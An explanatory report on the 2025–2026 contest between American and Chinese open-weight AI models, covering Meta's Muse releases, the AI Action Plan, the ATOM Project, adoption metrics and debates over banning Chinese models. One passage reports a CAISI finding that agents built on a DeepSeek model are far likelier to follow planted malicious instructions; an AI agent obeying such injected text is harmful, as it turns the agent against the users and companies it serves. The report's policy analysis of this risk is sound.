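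Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, with none of Llama's special conditions. Glimmer has 30 billion weights and can run on a good laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives published scores for it and a Qwen model of nearly the same size. Glimmer leads on 12 of the 22 ability tests and Qwen on the other 10, so Meta had roughly caught up in this class. Meta still had nothing in the smaller sizes, and models with fewer than ten billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track.

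Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, that made his national argument more explicitly than he had in 2024. He wrote that the leading AI systems should "encode our values", and that the best way to ensure this was to distribute American systems widely. He opposed restricting foreign open models, because he thought doing so would leave Americans with worse AI, but he supported export controls on chips.

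He also asked Washington for help. American laboratories, he wrote, face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and the United States cannot lead in open models unless it loosens those restrictions and protects distillation. In return he offered a modest commitment, that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published that summer also opposes sweeping restrictions on techniques for learning from existing models. Meta has a direct stake in training-data rules, since authors have sued it for training Llama on pirated copies of their books. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that openness gives Meta a political argument for government support.

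Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model that it had launched with closed weights five days earlier. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that this would take a few weeks. Meta published the weights nine weeks after the promise, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model.

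According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Its new licence has "limited commercial terms", under which "many developers" can use the model free. So Meta kept its promise, but on stricter terms than Glimmer's. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced a more capable model, Muse Wonder, whose weights it has not published.

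### Depending on one company

In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta didn't sell access to its models. Meta now sells access through a service for developers, and it wants ordinary users to pay as well. *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) describes Wonder as part of a push for subscription income. Zuckerberg expects Meta's AI agent to earn more per user than its apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). If he is right, every free copy of Meta's best model will compete with something Meta sells.

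Meta still has reasons to open its second-best models. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees these models as a way to reach computers that Meta does not control. That motive could keep useful American models coming for years, but it also makes another closed period likely whenever Meta decides that opening its models no longer benefits the company.

The first closed period hurt the United States a good deal because so much depended on Llama. Even in March 2026, Llama accounted for about two-thirds of the American model downloads that Lambert and Brand had counted. China's total depends even more heavily on Qwen, but several other Chinese laboratories were releasing strong large models. When Llama fell out of OpenRouter's top ten, DeepSeek and Xiaomi took most of the traffic.

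Llama's foreign users seem to have lost much less. AI Singapore, which had built on Llama, added other base models. A dominant supplier stopped producing new versions for a year, which makes this some of the best evidence available on whether open weights create dependence. If adopters had been locked in, they would have suffered or pressed Meta to continue, but most developers moved to Qwen. Washington therefore had little leverage to lose, though it did lose whatever prestige came with supplying the default model.

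Clegg compared Llama to both Linux and Android, but the two differ in who controls them. Hundreds of companies contribute to Linux, and development could continue if any one of them left. Google leads Android's development and decides when to publish its code. Llama was more like Android, and even harder for outsiders to continue. They could fine-tune Llama 3, but only Meta could train its successor, because it had never released the training data.

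## How have the US government and the ATOM Project responded?

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which made support for open models official policy. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. On 4 August, Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, a campaign that asked for much more than the plan offered.

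### What the Action Plan ordered

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, AGORA text) gives mostly domestic reasons for supporting open models. According to the plan, start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed supplier, organisations with sensitive data can keep it in-house, and academics need weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The plan's three-sentence geopolitical case is that America needs "leading open models founded on American values", and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in academic research and parts of business.

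The plan doesn't define American values in that passage, though the preceding section, on free speech, directs CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also doesn't describe what the United States would gain abroad from setting the standard. Clegg hadn't described this either when he argued for Llama.

The plan lets developers decide whether to publish weights and gives federal agencies five tasks. The first is to improve the market for computing power, so that small buyers can rent it much as traders buy commodities. *The White House's plan for open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, explains that a laboratory that wants 1,000 chips at a good price often has to commit for two or three years. The second and third tasks concern the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Agencies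 are to bring in more help from technology companies and prepare to run the programme permanently. Fourth, the White House science office is to write a new research strategy. Fifth, a Commerce Department agency is to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

All five tasks focus on Americans. None would introduce American models to developers in cities such as Jakarta or Nairobi, although the geopolitical argument is about global standards. The plan addresses foreign markets separately, through a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software to allies.

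The largest award came on 14 August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, to build fully open models for science. The foundation put up $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The foundation linked the award to the Action Plan, published three weeks earlier, but a grant of that size takes longer than that to arrange, and none of the five tasks involved paying anyone to train a model. CAISI also carried out its order to test Chinese models, starting with the DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025.

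Help for businesses seems to have come more slowly. On 1 September 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and to work with companies on those barriers (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The plan had given the department nearly the same task 13 months earlier.

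### Lambert's case for American open models

ATOM stands for American Truly Open Models. Lambert was then at Ai2, where he helped build its Olmo models, so he was arguing for the kind of work his employer did. He had first called the idea the American DeepSeek Project. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he presents it as a community movement that people can support by signing, and says he is not raising money or starting an organisation.

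Lambert argued that the United States had one serious open developer, Meta, while China had at least five laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one. On 4 August 2025, the top ten open models on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, were all Chinese. Lambert blamed this on the lack of other serious American open developers, not on Llama 4.

The main recommendation is at least one laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading chips. The essay later recommends several clusters of that size, so that one failed project would not end the effort and the teams could learn from each other. Ten thousand chips would let a laboratory train a large model and keep experimenting at the same time. Lambert wanted very large models, with 200 billion to more than 600 billion weights, and smaller related models for phones and laptops. He wanted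 the first of the very large models within 6 to 12 months.

ATOM differs from the Action Plan on how widely to spread computing power. Lambert supported cheaper rental and a bigger NAIRR, which would help many small groups, but he argued that computing power spread so thinly could not produce a leading model. The Ai2 award was more concentrated but still far too small. At roughly $30,000 each, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $300 million, twice the award, excluding the cost of a building and electricity.

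Lambert's main reason is research leadership. Scientists who study how to train models need a good model they can examine and retrain. They write papers about it, students learn on it, and the next important idea is likely to come from people who know it well. Google's researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies now share their research this way while American ones are abandoning the practice. Lambert mentions soft power in one sentence, about the "mindshare and other subtle soft power dynamics" that benefit whoever shares a technology.

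One objection to the research argument is that a student in Seattle can experiment on Qwen as easily as one in Hangzhou, and can publish the results in America. Lambert's answer depends on the word "truly". Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training data, which makes experiments on it hard to interpret. For *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Lambert and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and Olmo. Something in Qwen's earlier training probably explains the difference, but outsiders can't inspect the data to find out. This is a good argument for fully open models from any country. It is a weaker argument for American models that come without their training data, as most of those released since have.

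Lambert has continued to make this argument. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026), he summarizes ATOM as a case for research and innovation in the face of Chinese competition. In an October lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), he lists himself among those who support open models for the sake of science.

He left Ai2 in 2026, more pessimistic than when he started the campaign. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, he wrote that China was on course to become the global home of AI research within a few years, and that fully open methods for the later stages of training were falling further behind. That September he prepared testimony for Congress and published an expanded version, *The current balance of power in open models*, on Interconnects. On 2 October he introduced Trillium Labs, which aims to foster the "open science of frontier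 AI".

### New American models and how to score them

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, on 5 August 2025. ATOM had launched only the day before, so Lambert can't be credited with the release. Nvidia followed with the Nemotron 3 family and published much, but not all, of the training data. Reflection, a start-up that raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models, released Beam in October 2026, and Amazon has released Ergo. America now has several open developers, as Lambert wanted, but nearly all are companies that could change their minds about releasing open models, as Meta did.

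Total downloads favour old and small models, so Lambert and Brand divide a new model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size and age. They call this ratio the Relative Adoption Metric and sort models into seven size classes to calculate it.

A small Qwen3.5 model, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The tenth-ranked model of its size had 500,000 at that age, so the Qwen model's score was 4.8. The score uses the tenth-ranked model for comparison because one extremely popular model can badly distort an average.

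OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 in its first week and about 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which is about the same size, scored 17 after one week and 19 after two, then fell to 11 by day 60. A Qwen3.5 model in the same class scored about 7 at 30 and 60 days.

The two American models faced little competition in that class, which covers models with 100 to 250 billion weights. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the second most downloaded, an old Mistral model, had 6.1 million. Many of the best-known Chinese models belong to the next class up. In that larger class, GLM-5, from the Beijing company Zhipu, also scored 20 after a month. Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM together had about 54 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, a small fraction of Qwen's total.

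China still had the best open model in December 2026. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis on 3 December. Meta says Muse Spark Open is the strongest American open model. Lambert and Brand found earlier in the year that China led by less in quality than in downloads. They attribute this to people picking the best free model by default, so that a small advantage in quality wins a large share of users. If they are right, an American laboratory could win many of those users back with a modest improvement.

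### Kimi K3 and the dispute over restrictions

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights later that month. The model came first in a ranking for building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* adds that Chinese models then held nine of the top ten places on OpenRouter's leaderboard, and that Nvidia was the only American company on it.

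The Pentagon began blocking DeepSeek's chatbot on its computers in January 2025, and that December Congress ordered it to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. After Kimi K3's release, officials considered measures that would also affect private users. The White House and Congress were weighing proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. They also considered sanctions such as the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled technology. The Commerce Department had made no such designation by mid-October. Listing Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would make it harder for the company to buy American chips but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi.

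Distillation is one of the grievances behind these proposals. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which they could use to train their own. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil American closed models. He proposed more American open models as the remedy (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Those would give customers an alternative to the distilled models but wouldn't stop the distillation. Banning downloads of Chinese weights wouldn't stop it either, because distilling Claude requires access to its answers, and Anthropic has to police that access itself.

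The security worries are more serious. CAISI found in 2025 that software agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow planted malicious instructions. A company can avoid this risk by choosing another model, but that won't protect it from a criminal who uses open weights to attack it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, in The Next Web (October 2026), reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The model still scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for its predecessor. At the end of that month, after a run of disclosures of critical software flaws that became known as "Black October", Lambert asked on Interconnects whether he had been wrong about open models and cyber risk.

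More than 200 companies and organisations opposed broad limits in a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outsiders can find flaws in an open model that a closed company might miss. On distillation, they wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies against unlawful extraction. The signatories included Google, Amazon and Lambert's Interconnects.

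OpenAI also signed the letter, but Anthropic's name is not on it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as opposing open models two days before the letter's date. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and called for a national system to evaluate new models quickly.

Supporters of openness often cite Linux, the free operating system. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that Linux runs on all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers, and credits the many people who can find and fix its bugs. The comparison works better for ordinary defects, which a new version can repair, than for a dangerous ability, because someone who wants to use that ability will keep the old version.

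A ban would also hurt American science. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A ban would be hard to enforce against people who already have copies, though the government could probably stop American cloud companies from hosting the models. A limit based on a model's abilities would also restrict American releases. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally protect developers who meet set conditions.

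By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In November, Meyers was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, a month before Kimi K3, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the wider arrangement as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

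Critics think the June order damaged trust in American AI because it proved that a foreign customer could lose a model overnight through no fault of its own. Earlier that year, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Lambert had asked why anyone abroad would let "a single U.S. company (or government)" control their access to such a technology. In that post on Interconnects, he and the policy writer Dean Ball concluded that over five to ten years open models would be the stable choice for centres of power. Their worry was hypothetical until the June order, when paying customers lost access.

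No published survey measures how much the order reduced trust. The order probably helped open-weight models in general more than it helped China, since a downloaded copy of gpt-oss is as protected from Commerce Department action as a copy of Qwen. But the best model that a foreign government or company can download and keep is currently Chinese.

The order also alarmed American supporters of open models. A week later, Lambert and Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that the government might regulate or ban open models next, perhaps unintentionally. Days before Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert wrote in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that this was the most serious test yet for open AI. He argued that earlier campaigns against open AI had been only talk, but officials had now shown with closed models what enforcement could look like.

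### Would free American models hurt American companies?

The Action Plan and ATOM call for more free American models, which would compete with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A Letter a Day, an investment newsletter, argues that open models limit what the closed companies can charge, reduce their profit margins and split the market. AT&T already uses open models, some of them Chinese, for about a quarter of its AI work and expects to reach 80%, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. If many customers did the same, American laboratories would have less money to train the models that keep the country ahead.

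The usual reply is that Chinese models are free anyway, so keeping American weights private would not save OpenAI's sales to AT&T and would leave AT&T with fewer American models to switch to. This is convincing for customers who will use Chinese models. But Lambert himself notes in his essay that some American industries have been slow to adopt them for fear of backdoors and insecure code. A bank that refuses to use Chinese models such as Qwen may now be paying OpenAI, and OpenAI could lose that business to a good free American model.

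Another reply is that the money moves to other American companies, such as sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. That is plausible, but many of the people who make this argument would receive the money. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* notes that Nvidia gains when many developers train models and none is big enough to design its own chips.

In *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026), Lambert argues that laboratories can save money by learning from each other's published work. Most of the computing power behind a leading model goes on research and experiments, and much less on the final training run. In China, where all the leading laboratories publish, each can avoid repeating some of the others' experiments, so all of them can keep going on less money than outsiders expect. American companies would get this saving only if several strong ones shared their work,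 but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two with the most to teach, keep their best models closed.

The threat to revenue may also be smaller than the newsletter suggests. The newsletter estimates that running an open model on your own machines costs 70 to 500 times less than paying for a leading closed one. Mozilla found a much smaller saving at the top of the market in September 2026, when the best open model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index. Closed models still held the top four places, and open ones trailed by about four months, a lead that closed companies can sell for as long as customers will pay extra for earlier access.
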